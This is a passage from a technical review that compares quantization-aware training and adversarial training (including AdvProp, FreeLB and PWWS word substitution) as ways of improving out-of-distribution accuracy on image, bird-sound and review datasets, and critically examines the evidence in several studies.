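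They also tested 7-bit QAT on two datasets from WILDS, a collection of natural shifts. In the Amazon product review dataset, the test reviews come from people absent from the training data, and the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. QAT raised this score from 71.9% to 79.2% in distribution and from 53.8% to 55.9% out of distribution. The gap between the two grew from 18.1 to 23.3 points because most of the gain was in distribution.

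On Camelyon17, which tests models on tissue images from an unseen hospital, OOD accuracy rose from 70.3% to 78.4%. Much of this improvement could be due to chance, because standard training had a margin of ±6.4 points and models with similar ID accuracy are known to vary widely in OOD accuracy on this dataset.

### Losses on the same datasets

Jiang and colleagues trained an unrounded network in the standard way, then continued with QAT, rounding both weights and activations. On DomainNet, OOD accuracy fell from 40.95% to 39.14% at 4 bits and to 39.10% at 8 bits. Another QAT method, which scales the gradient to account for rounding error, gave 38.74% at 4 bits and 39.24% at 8 bits.

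The similar results at 4 and 8 bits are hard to explain by rounding alone, because 8-bit rounding steps are about a sixteenth as large and should do far less harm. A more likely cause is something common to both settings, possibly the length of training. The QAT networks trained for 50,000 steps after the 15,000 steps of standard training. The paper reports no unrounded network with the same extra training, so its results don't separate the loss caused by rounding from the loss caused by training for too long on the same images.

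The losses on PACS were much larger. At 4 bits, OOD accuracy fell from 85.29% to 57.4%, but ID accuracy also fell, from 96.42% to 80.44%. The error rate grew more than fivefold on ID data and about threefold on OOD data. Because these networks became much worse at recognising objects in any domain, their low OOD accuracy is weak evidence on whether QAT makes a network sensitive to shift in particular. OfficeHome accuracy at 3 bits followed a similar pattern, falling from 78.44% to 59.58% ID and from 60.31% to 38.15% OOD.

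The same seven researchers reported 58.98% accuracy for 4-bit QAT on PACS in an earlier paper, *GAQAT* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024). Its apparent support for the later results is not independent. Both papers use identical figures for standard training, and in each of the four PACS domains, the earlier QAT result equals the later mean plus its standard deviation, which for two runs is the better run's result.

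The two papers also describe different ways of choosing among saved networks. Jiang and colleagues used accuracy on the test domain in the earlier paper and accuracy on the training domains in the later one. Both papers report the same figures for standard training, so one of the descriptions can't be right for those figures. If the researchers chose the baseline on test data, it had an unfair advantage in the later comparison. That could explain part of a 1.8-point loss on DomainNet, but hardly a 28-point loss on PACS.

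### An added flatness objective

Jiang and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses to sharp minima. They cite earlier work in which quantization made the loss surface sharper, and they plot the same effect in one of their own PACS networks. Their remedy, FQAT, explicitly rewards flatness during QAT.

At each training step, the program computes the usual gradient for the rounded network. It then moves the stored weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, rounds them again and computes a second gradient. The update averages the two gradients. The procedure resembles adversarial training, except that it applies the worst-case change to the weights instead of the pixels.

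Adding this objective directly gave the step size s of each layer two gradients. In some layers they pointed in opposite directions and nearly cancelled, so the step size stopped improving. The ordinary gradient in these layers tended to keep the same sign from one training step to the next, and FQAT uses this pattern to detect the problem. Every few hundred steps, it calculates how often the sign has changed. If the share is below a threshold such as 0.3, it ignores the ordinary gradient for that step size until the next check. For example, the signs + + + + − − change once in five opportunities, a share of 0.2, so only the flatness gradient would adjust the step size. With + − − + + −, the share is 0.6 and both gradients stay in use.

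Each cell in the table gives ID accuracy and then OOD accuracy, in percent.

| Training | DomainNet, 4 bits | DomainNet, 8 bits | PACS, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, unrounded | 62.04, 40.95 | 62.04, 40.95 | 96.42, 85.29 |
| QAT | 60.95, 39.14 | 60.97, 39.10 | 80.44, 57.40 |
| QAT with flatness objective | 61.79, 40.07 | 63.21, 41.10 | 78.98, 55.66 |
| FQAT | 62.52, 40.60 | 63.39, 41.27 | 81.26, 59.42 |

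At 8 bits on DomainNet, FQAT was slightly more accurate than the unrounded network. It gained 2.17 points over plain QAT, but the flatness objective alone gained 2.00, so using gradients selectively made little difference there. Selective gradient use mattered more on PACS, where the flatness objective alone lowered accuracy, but FQAT was still 26 points less accurate than standard training.

The DomainNet result shows that an 8-bit network can match an unrounded one on unseen domains, but not that rounding helps, because only the 8-bit network was trained with a flatness objective. The unrounded network might have improved as much or more if it had been trained with the same objective for the same number of steps.

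The two studies also disagree about whether QAT makes minima flatter. Javed and colleagues moved the weights of PACS networks a fixed distance in 100 random directions and found that the loss rose less after QAT than after standard training. *QGen* suggests that the studies may disagree because many measures of flatness ignore the size of the weights. A change of 0.01 is 50% of a weight of 0.02 but only 0.5% of a weight of 2, so a network with large weights can look flat because the test changes them proportionally less. The weights of an unrounded ResNet-18 for ImageNet had a total length (L2 norm) of 415, compared with 85 for its 8-bit version.

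Accounting for weight size can reverse the ranking. For one CIFAR-10 network, the score that ignores weight size rose from 2.3 without rounding to 4.2 at 8 bits, while the score that accounts for it fell from 7.6 to 6.4 (lower means flatter). Even if QAT does find flatter minima, as *QGen* indicates, they need not bring higher accuracy. Across 243 CIFAR-10 networks at each precision, mean accuracy on ordinary test images was 88.05% without rounding, 88.01% at 8 bits and 87.7% at 4 bits.

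### How the two experiments differ

The two teams used the same network design and the same basic QAT method, but little else was the same.

| | Javed and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | ImageNet, with labels | MoCo v2, without labels |
| What they rounded | Weights | Weights and activations |
| Bits | 7; also 2 to 8 on PACS | 3 to 5 on PACS, 3 on OfficeHome, 4, 5 and 8 on DomainNet |
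| Start of rounding | Partway through training | After standard training |
| Steps with rounding | 3,000; 7,000 on DomainNet | 20,000; 50,000 on DomainNet |
| Domains left out of DomainNet | One at a time | Two at a time |
| Runs per result | 3 | 2 |

The number of bits explains surprisingly little. The two studies overlap at 3, 4 and 5 bits on PACS, and the OOD accuracies there, in percent, are far apart:

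| Bits | Weights only | Weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| 5 | 85.3 | 57.4 |
| 4 | 84.3 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 83.3 | 54.4 |

At 3 and 4 bits, QAT lowered accuracy by about one point in one study and about 30 points in the other. In-distribution accuracy differed in the same way. At 5 bits, it was 97.0% when only weights were rounded and 80.1% when both weights and activations were rounded. The number of runs can't explain gaps this large either, since repeated runs differed by only a few points on average.

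Rounding the activations is a more plausible cause. The noise derivation covers only the weights, which are the same for every image, whereas activations depend on the image. Training sets the range of the activation grid using familiar domains. If a sketch produces larger activations than any photograph did, the network clips them, and training has not adapted it to that clipping. Rounded activations could therefore be a particular problem under distribution shift. But neither study compares networks with and without rounded activations, and clipping on unfamiliar images would not explain the loss of ID accuracy on PACS.

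The two studies also began rounding at different points in training. Among the starting points that Javed and colleagues tried on PACS, the gain was largest when rounding began at step 2,000 and nearly gone when it began at step 4,000. Jiang and colleagues began after all 5,000 steps of standard training, when the network had already settled into a minimum. However, they then trained for another 20,000 steps, which gave the network plenty of time to leave that minimum. A late start also seems more likely to remove a gain than to cause a loss of 28 points.

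### Whether pretraining explains the conflict

Jiang and colleagues offer their own explanation, citing the argument that pretraining on ImageNet leaks information about the test domains, so a network can score well on a supposedly unseen domain by retaining what it learned in pretraining. They therefore used MoCo v2, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image.

To test this explanation, they repeated 4-bit QAT with ImageNet pretraining on one PACS domain, art paintings. Accuracy rose from 51.07% to 76.51%, and they conclude that pretraining accounts for the conflict. The 51.07% came from the better of their two MoCo runs, which averaged 46.25%, so the average improvement may be larger.

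The test shows that pretraining strongly affects the accuracy of a QAT network. The test would also need a standard network with ImageNet pretraining to show that pretraining changes the effect of QAT. The table gives accuracy on art paintings in percent. The accuracy for standard training with MoCo v2 comes from the earlier paper by Jiang and colleagues.

| Pretraining | Standard | 4-bit QAT | Effect of QAT |
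|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 84.62 | 51.07 | −33.55 |
| ImageNet | Not reported | 76.51 | Unknown |

QAT would improve accuracy in the bottom row only if the missing figure were below 76.51%, at least 8 points worse than standard training with MoCo v2. This is unlikely because Javed and colleagues got 89.8% on art paintings with ImageNet pretraining and standard training. If that figure carried over to the other team's set-up, 4-bit QAT would have lowered accuracy by about 13 points instead of 34. Pretraining would then explain much of the size of the loss, but QAT would still lower accuracy.

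Leaked information about the test domains should help standard training as well as QAT, so leakage can't by itself explain why QAT did better in one study. It also can't explain why ID accuracy on PACS fell by 16 points in the other, because that score involves only the training domains. A simpler possible explanation is that the MoCo network was harder to round, for instance because its activations covered a wider range, but nobody has tested this.

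A fairly small experiment could settle the question. A team could train ResNet-50 on PACS with both kinds of pretraining and, for each, compare an unrounded network, one with rounded weights, and one with rounded weights and activations, all trained for the same number of steps. The disagreement between the two studies might be due to just one of these six combinations.

### QAT as a restraint on fine-tuning

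Javed and colleagues found that QAT still improved accuracy when networks were pretrained on much larger datasets. With a ResNeXt-50 network pretrained on a billion Instagram images, QAT raised mean accuracy over the five datasets from 67.7% to 71.8%. They also fine-tuned CLIP, a vision-language model that learns to match images with written descriptions, on the training domains. Using QAT instead of standard training raised its accuracy from 59.9% to 63.1% on DomainNet and from 83.0% to 86.7% on OfficeHome.

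Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Can Less Precise Be More Reliable?*, got a less favourable result with CLIP. They rounded the weights and activations of its image network and mostly used very short QAT, with 100 training steps on captioned images unrelated to the tests. QAT improved accuracy on blurred and noisy CIFAR images but slightly lowered it on four harder variants of ImageNet. One of these variants consists of sketches and another of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the kinds of image found in PACS.

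They attribute both effects to a loss of fine detail. When they split the network's feature maps into frequencies, they found that rounding had weakened the high frequencies most. That should help with blur and noise, much as a low-pass filter did on CIFAR-10-C. But recognising an unusual rendition of an object may require the details that rounding removes.

QAT also made CLIP depend more on backgrounds. Bouguerra and colleagues compared CLIP's accuracy on photographs of animals in common settings with its accuracy on photographs of the same animals in uncommon ones, such as a polar bear in a jungle. Accuracy was lower in the uncommon settings, and QAT widened the gap from 16.7 to 17.9 points for a model trained on OpenAI's image collection and from 23.1 to 24.8 points for one trained on LAION, a public collection of web images. These increases are small, but they go against the idea that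 QAT leads a network to more general features.

The two CLIP experiments may disagree because Javed and colleagues fine-tuned the model on labelled images from a few domains, while Bouguerra and colleagues did not. Such fine-tuning can overwrite general knowledge from pretraining. If rounding limits how far the network adapts to those domains, it would preserve some of that knowledge. Without the fine-tuning, QAT had little knowledge loss to prevent, which left only the error that rounding introduces. Consistent with this, CLIPood, a method designed to fine-tune CLIP for unfamiliar data, reached 63.5% on DomainNet and 87.0% on OfficeHome, almost the same as QAT.

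This explanation is a guess, but it is easy to test. A lower learning rate or fewer training steps would also keep a network close to its pretrained state. If either raised accuracy on sketches as much as 7-bit rounding does, a developer who wants only better OOD accuracy would not need QAT.

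## Large-scale photographs and bird recordings: adversarial training under natural shift

On small photographs, adversarial training with a suitable radius reduced the harm from simulated blur. Real photographs also come out blurred when the camera shakes or focuses on the wrong thing. In 2021, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested several versions of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet on both kinds of blur. These are some of their error rates, in percent:

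| Training | Clean | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom | Mean, simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 61 | 73 | 61 | 64 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Adversarial | 46.2 | 80 | 71 | 72 | 71 | 74 | 71.6 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 52 | 65 | 46 | 51 | 54 | 54.4 |

On real blur, the adversarially trained network's error rate was 12.9 points higher than the standard network's. It also did worse on three of the four kinds of simulated blur, so it had almost no gain there that could have carried over to real blur. Results on simulated blur predicted results on real blur well, since the nine versions of the network rank in nearly the same order on both.

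Much of the harm from adversarial training probably comes from lower accuracy overall. The standard network correctly classified 76.1% of clean photographs and 41.3% of photographs with real blur, while the adversarially trained network correctly classified 53.8% and 28.4%. Both networks kept a little over half of their clean accuracy on the blurred photographs.

A smaller radius might do less harm. In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, a ResNet-50 reached 62.4% on ImageNet after adversarial training with a radius of 4 brightness levels and 47.9% with a radius of 8. A clean accuracy of 53.8% therefore suggests a radius between those two. On small photographs, Kireev and colleagues got much better results with a radius of 1 than with 8.

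### Seven natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested seven natural shifts. Four use newly collected images. ImageNetV2 repeats the collection of the ImageNet test set, ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and in varied rooms, and the other two consist of single video frames. Two more tests use the same videos but count a frame as correct only if the network also correctly classifies all its neighbouring frames, of which there are up to 20. The seventh, ImageNet-A, contains photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassified.

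Adversarial training helped most with neighbouring video frames, which look almost the same to a person, as a perturbed image and its original do. The adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness, relative to their accuracy on single frames, of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other.

Adversarially trained networks still made more errors than standard networks. Among ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training gave an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on the first set of videos, but accuracy was 8.5 points lower than with standard training. If the standard network lies close to the line, lower accuracy on single frames reduced video accuracy by about 13 points, and greater stability raised it by about 4. On the second set, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and accuracy was 0.7 points lower than with standard training.

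The benefit was weaker or absent for larger changes. Taori and colleagues correlated the networks' effective robustness to pixel attacks with their effective robustness to each natural shift. The correlations were 0.84 and 0.70 for neighbouring frames, 0.30 and 0.35 for single frames, and slightly negative for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 2.2% accuracy for the standard ResNet-50 and 1.7% for the adversarially trained one, even though the choice of photographs put the standard network at a disadvantage.

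On ImageNetV2, the two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were 0.5 points (radius 4) and 1.4 points (radius 8) above the line, while a standard ResNet-50 was 0.8 points below it. These advantages are too small to make up for ImageNet accuracies that were 14 and 28 points lower.

The testbed also includes a ResNet-50 trained with Mixup. Its ImageNet accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network, and its ImageNetV2 accuracy was 0.5 points below the line. Other standard ResNet-50 networks ranged from 0.8 points below the line to 0.3 points above it. Mixup therefore seems to have improved accuracy on ImageNetV2 only by raising accuracy in general.

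### Greater reliance on backgrounds

Lower accuracy in general may not be the only problem. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training makes a network rely more on incidental cues, such as the water behind a duck. They start from a linear model, which predicts a number y from a weighted sum of features. If an attack can change the features x by up to ε, the largest possible error is

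|y − ⟨x, θ⟩| + ε · ‖θ‖

The first term is the error without an attack. In the second term, ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights. For an attack with an L2 limit, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For an attack with a limit per feature, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Suppose that an object feature and a background feature both always equal the correct answer in the training data. A model can use only the object feature, with weights of 1 and 0, or both features equally, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Both models are always correct on this data without an attack. An L2 attack of size 0.2 can shift the first model's prediction by 0.2 but the second's by only 0.2 · √0.5, or about 0.14, because the attack must be split across two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model. If the object feature is then 1 and the background feature is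 −1, the first model correctly predicts 1, but the second predicts 0.

An attack that limits the change to each feature can shift both models' predictions by 0.2, so it creates no such preference. This changes if the background feature has a larger scale. If the background feature is always three times the object feature in training, a model can use the background alone with a weight of 1/3, and the attack can shift its prediction by only 0.07.

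Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 residual networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, half with an L2 limit on the perturbation and half with a per-pixel limit. One test used two versions of ImageNet-9, which places objects on new backgrounds. The background comes from another image of the same class in one version and from an image of a random class in the other. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a network relies on the background.

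This difference was larger than for standard networks in 9 of the 10 networks trained with an L2 limit and 5 of the 10 trained with a per-pixel limit, which fits the linear model. Random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for one trained with an L2 radius of 5.

A second test used Waterbirds, a dataset that places cut-out birds on backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, land birds appear on land and water birds on water. The team retrained only the last layer of each network on these images. Mismatched backgrounds then reduced accuracy more than they did with standard training in all 10 networks adversarially trained with an L2 limit and in 6 of the 10 trained with a per-pixel limit.

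Both datasets consist of composite images, so the team also tested the networks on ObjectNet. They divided each network's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy and found that the ratio was lower after adversarial training. The corresponding ratio for the ImageNet version of the corruption benchmark, which keeps the original backgrounds, was roughly constant.

The ratio is a poor control for accuracy, though. On a probit line with a slope of 1, if a network with 75% ID accuracy has 35% OOD accuracy, one with 60% ID accuracy has 21% OOD accuracy. The ratio falls from 0.47 to 0.35, although both networks have the same effective robustness. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so a lower score there may not come from backgrounds. The ImageNet-9 result is more convincing because networks with a per-pixel limit also lost general accuracy, yet only half of them had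 a larger difference than the standard networks.

Another experiment supports the idea that incidental cues can help against attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted the images in five CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and those in the other five slightly green, with some exceptions, then trained networks on them without any attacks. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the network was on attacked test images with the same pattern. A cue can therefore protect a network from small perturbations while making it more vulnerable to a change of scene.

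### Artistic renditions and AdvProp

Adversarial training has had more success with ImageNet-R, which shows 200 ImageNet classes as paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions. Taori and colleagues found that one adversarially trained network lay 22.7 points above the line and was 5.7 points more accurate than its standard counterpart. The adversarially trained network also had extra layers that remove noise from its internal features, but these may not be essential. All three adversarially trained networks from the same source in the testbed did well on renditions, and judging by its name, one of them probably lacks the extra layers.

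The gain doesn't extend to every network. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 68.6%. The gap between its error on ImageNet-R and its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, because its error on the photographs rose by more. Adversarial training may help with renditions because it reduces reliance on fine texture, which a cartoon or sculpture often lacks, but this is a guess.

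The main drawback of adversarial training is that it lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to differences in the statistics of clean and perturbed images. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract the mean of each internal channel over a batch of images and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on perturbed ones. An even mixture has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. Normalising with these values shifts the clean mean to about −0.3 and the perturbed mean to about 0.3, instead of bringing both to 0.

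Their method, AdvProp, uses two sets of normalisation layers. According to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), the program first perturbs a batch of clean images using the auxiliary set, then trains on both batches, with the main set for clean images and the auxiliary set for perturbed ones. Both batches share all other weights. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that the network drops the auxiliary layers at test time, so its predictions take no more computation than they would without AdvProp.

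Xie and colleagues applied AdvProp to EfficientNet-B7, a large image network. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 6.5 on corrupted photographs, 4.8 on photographs with altered textures and 7.0 on ImageNet-A. Most of the gain on ImageNet-A may reflect higher ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that, for networks better than a ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so the 0.7-point gain on ImageNet would account for 5 or 6 of the 7 points.

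ImageNetV2 is a better test because its photographs were not selected for difficulty. The testbed includes EfficientNets in several sizes from B1 to B7, with and without AdvProp. All the networks below also used AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image alterations. Each arrow goes from the network without AdvProp to the one with it.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
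|---|---|---|
| B1 | 78.72 → 78.54 | −0.07 → −0.23 |
| B2 | 79.78 → 79.74 | 0.17 → −0.25 |
| B3 | 81.05 → 81.09 | 0.17 → 0.29 |
| B4 | 82.55 → 82.69 | 0.17 → 0.42 |
| B5 | 83.63 → 84.30 | 0.25 → 0.51 |
| B6 | 84.13 → 84.76 | 0.14 → 0.75 |
| B7 | 84.33 → 85.09 | 0.32 → 0.66 |

AdvProp slightly lowered both scores for B1 and B2 and raised both for all the larger networks. If the line has a slope of about 1 in this range, B7 gained roughly 1.1 points on ImageNetV2. Its average accuracy on corrupted photographs rose by about 6 points, so only a small part of that gain appeared on new photographs. But at least in large networks, AdvProp meets Taori and colleagues' standard for a useful method because it improves both effective and relative robustness.

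It also takes much longer to train. With a five-step attack, each batch needs about seven forward and backward passes instead of one: five for the attack, one for the clean images and one for the perturbed ones. *Fast AdvProp* reports that AdvProp did much worse when training was cut to 15 epochs (passes through the data) to fit an ordinary compute budget.

### Bird recordings

Adversarial training also improved results in a study of bird sounds by Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. They trained networks to identify the species in five-second clips from Xeno-canto, a public collection in which most recordings focus on a single bird. They then tested the networks on clips from fixed recorders in the field, which have more background noise and often several species singing at once.

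Both networks classify spectrograms, images that show the strength of each pitch over time. One is a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network designed for images. The other, AudioProtoPNet, has the same main body but identifies species by comparing a clip with learned prototypes of their sounds.

For each clip x with labels y, the program minimises

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x + δ), f(x))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original clip. The second penalises the network f when its predictions for the original and perturbed clips differ. The perturbation δ comes from a single attack step and can change each spectrogram value by up to 0.1 standard deviations. The program also shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, to steer training towards flatter minima.

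Each species' score measures how highly the network ranks the clips that contain it, and is 1 if all of them rank above the rest. The table averages these scores over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The size of the shift is the difference between training and test clips in the internal features of a separate bird-sound model. Arrows point from results with ordinary training to results with adversarial training.

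| Test recordings | Size of shift | ConvNeXt | AudioProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon basin | 10,925 | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| NIPS4Bplus | 8,724 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 7,945 | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| Hawaii | 7,692 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
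| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.50 |
| Mean | – | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.42 |

The team chose the perturbation radius on an eighth set of field recordings that they did not use for testing, so the choice did not inflate these results. They also tried attacks that distort the network's internal features instead of raising its loss. Training with these attacks raised the average score by less, to 0.39 for ConvNeXt and 0.41 for AudioProtoPNet.

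Heinrich and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps more when the shift is larger. The rank correlation between shift size and average gain was 0.43, or 0.75 for the attacks on internal features. This is weak evidence, because with only seven datasets a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The team trained each network five times but reported only the run with the lowest validation loss, so the variation between runs is unknown.

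However, the share of clips for which the network's top prediction was correct rose on average only from 56% to 57% for ConvNeXt and from 54% to 57% for AudioProtoPNet. On the High Sierra Nevada recordings, it fell from 61% to 53% for ConvNeXt. Common species dominate this measure, so adversarial training may have helped more with rare ones. The study gives no scores on held-out Xeno-canto recordings, so the gains could also reflect better recognition of bird sounds in general.

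It is also unclear which part of the training helped. On the recordings used to choose the radius, ConvNeXt's score rose from 0.47 to 0.53 with a radius of 0.001 and to 0.56 with 0.1. AudioProtoPNet's score rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and 0.59 at the same radii. Perturbing the weights may therefore account for much of the gain. But tiny changes to a spectrogram can matter too, since a ten-step attack with a radius of 0.001 lowered the score of an ordinarily trained ConvNeXt by about 16%. Training a network with perturbed weights and unaltered clips would separate the two effects.

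Both the ordinary and the adversarial training used a form of Mixup that blends up to three recordings, so the gain from adversarial training came on top of any benefit from Mixup. Blending suits sound better than photographs because two birds singing at once produce the sum of their songs.

The bird networks may have avoided the losses seen on photographs because they also trained on unaltered inputs, as in AdvProp. The type of shift could also matter, since wind and distant traffic add a little energy across a spectrogram, which resembles a small perturbation more than a new camera angle does.

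### The size of shift that the theory covers

A theoretical argument also connects adversarial training with OOD accuracy. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, measure a shift by its Wasserstein distance, which is how much the images in one collection must change to become their partners in another. In the strictest version, it is the largest change that any image needs under the best pairing, so a shift of size r means that every new image lies within r of an image from the original distribution.

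If a network's loss stays nearly constant around each training image, its loss on slightly shifted images should therefore stay low too. Yi and colleagues make this precise. Suppose that changes of up to 2r to the training images alter the loss by at most ε on average. Then, for any shift of size r or less,

OOD loss ≤ training loss + ε + M · √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · ln 2 + 2 ln(1/c) ] / n )

Here d is the number of values in an image, D is the largest total difference between two images, M is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training images, and c is the chance that the bound fails. Adversarial training directly reduces the loss on perturbed images, which helps keep ε small.

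The last term makes the bound useless as a numerical prediction for photographs. For CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, D could be as large as 3,072. With a radius of 8/255, the exponent is about 6 million, and no realistic number of training images could offset it. The bound also compares a network's OOD loss with its own training loss, so a network that does poorly on all images could satisfy it. It does not guarantee a lower OOD loss than standard training would give.

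Yi and colleagues tested image networks on corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and state that their bounds do not apply to large shifts such as ImageNet-R, where most pixels change. A new place or camera angle also changes pixels too much for the bounds to apply. If a white pole in front of a dark hedge moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels at its edges change by nearly the full brightness range, about 30 times a perturbation radius of 8/255. A photograph from another forest differs at almost every pixel. The theory therefore can't explain why some adversarially trained networks did well on paintings and sculptures, and gives no reason to expect a gain on photographs from a new camera.

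## Film reviews and other text: adversarial training by changing words

In the study by Hu and colleagues, adversarial training did best on reviews, where it raised accuracy on both shifted test sets. It works differently on text because a program can't change a word slightly. Changing a pixel from 100 to 102 leaves the photograph looking the same, but replacing the word "good" can weaken the meaning ("decent"), reverse it ("bad") or make the sentence ungrammatical.

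There are also too many possible changes to try them all. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) points out that a text of N words with M substitutes for each has (M + 1)ᴺ − 1 altered versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion for 20 words with 5 substitutes each. Researchers therefore either search only a small fraction of these versions or perturb the numbers that represent the words inside the network.

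### Replacing words with PWWS

Hu and colleagues used probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), a search method that Ren, Deng and colleagues published in 2019. Its substitutes come mainly from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. For each word i, PWWS finds the synonym that most reduces the probability of the correct class and records the reduction, ΔPᵢ. It also replaces the word with a marker for an unknown word and records how far the probability falls, which is the word's saliency, Sᵢ. The two numbers give a score:

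scoreᵢ = ( exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ) ) · ΔPᵢ

PWWS then replaces words in order of their scores until the prediction changes. The example below uses the sentence "The scenes are terribly well done" and invented probabilities. For simplicity, only three words have synonyms and count towards the sum. The network initially gives "favourable" a probability of 0.80.

| Word | Saliency | Best substitute | ΔP | Weight | Score |
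|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| well | 0.30 | considerably | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| done | 0.10 | perform | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.049 |
| terribly | −0.10 | awfully | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.013 |

PWWS replaces "well" first, which lowers the probability to 0.55. The prediction is still "favourable", so PWWS also replaces "done". If this lowers the probability to 0.42, the prediction changes and the search stops. The result is "The scenes are terribly considerably perform", which contains the same two substitutions as an example in Hu and colleagues' paper. WordNet lists "considerably" as a synonym of "well" because of phrases such as "well over an hour", and PWWS does not check which sense the sentence uses.

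Adversarial training adds the altered review to the training data with its original label, which may no longer be right. In a test of a different word-replacement attack, reported in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), 20 volunteers judged the sentiment of 100 altered texts, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. The same paper reports that adding 1,000 altered reviews to the IMDb training set did not make a network more robust on test reviews, although the network classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly.

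### Perturbing and blending embeddings

A network first converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. These numbers can change by any amount, so projected gradient descent works on them almost as it does on pixels. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, apply it to the embeddings of a whole text, with an L2 limit of ε on the total change δ. Each step moves δ a distance α in the direction of the gradient g, whose length is ‖g‖, and the projection Π shortens δ if it is longer than ε:

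δ ← Π( δ + α · g/‖g‖ )

Suppose a text has one word with a two-number embedding, g is (3, 4), α is 0.1 and ε is 0.15. δ starts at zero, and the first step changes it to (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1. If the gradient stays the same, the second step gives (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2, and the projection shortens it to (0.09, 0.12).

In ordinary adversarial training, only the final perturbation affects the weights. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all K steps and then updates the weights once. Computing these gradients adds little work because each step already needs a backward pass, but training still takes about K times as much computation as standard training. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) gives typical settings of three steps and a radius between 0.15 and 0.6.

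A perturbed embedding usually matches no real word, so FreeLB adds no new words to the training text. Zhu and colleagues describe their attack as strictly stronger than one that replaces words, since it can make changes that no replacement could. But this is true only for replacements within the attack's radius, and a synonym's embedding may lie well outside it.

Unlike adversarial training on photographs, FreeLB tends to raise accuracy on ordinary test data. Zhu and colleagues applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, language models pretrained on large text collections and then fine-tuned for a particular task. The average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for a BERT model and from 88.5 to 88.8 for a larger RoBERTa model. If FreeLB also raises accuracy on shifted text, the gain may therefore come from its general improvement in accuracy.

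Mixup also needs embeddings, because there is no word halfway between "great" and "dull". If their embeddings are (0.8, 0.2) and (−0.6, 0.4), a blend with λ = 0.9 is (0.66, 0.22). The program pads the shorter of two reviews, blends the embeddings at each position, and blends the labels in the same proportion. But words at the same position in two reviews are seldom related. The program can instead blend hidden states, the values that the network computes from the embeddings. In a recurrent network, the state after the last word summarises the whole review, so the program can blend two summaries. Hu and colleagues do not say which form of Mixup they used on reviews or discuss its accuracy on the shifted ones.

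### The vocabulary explanation

Hu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helped because the substituted words also occur in the shifted reviews. They note that "considerably" and "perform" are in the vocabulary of those reviews. This is plausible for their network, an LSTM with 2.7 million weights trained on only 5,000 reviews. Many words would have appeared rarely or never in those training reviews, and PWWS could have added examples of some of them.

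But common words such as "perform" occur in almost any large collection of reviews, probably including the IMDb training set, so overlap between the substitutes and the shifted reviews is weak evidence for the explanation. It holds only if PWWS added words the network hadn't already learned and if this gap had caused errors.

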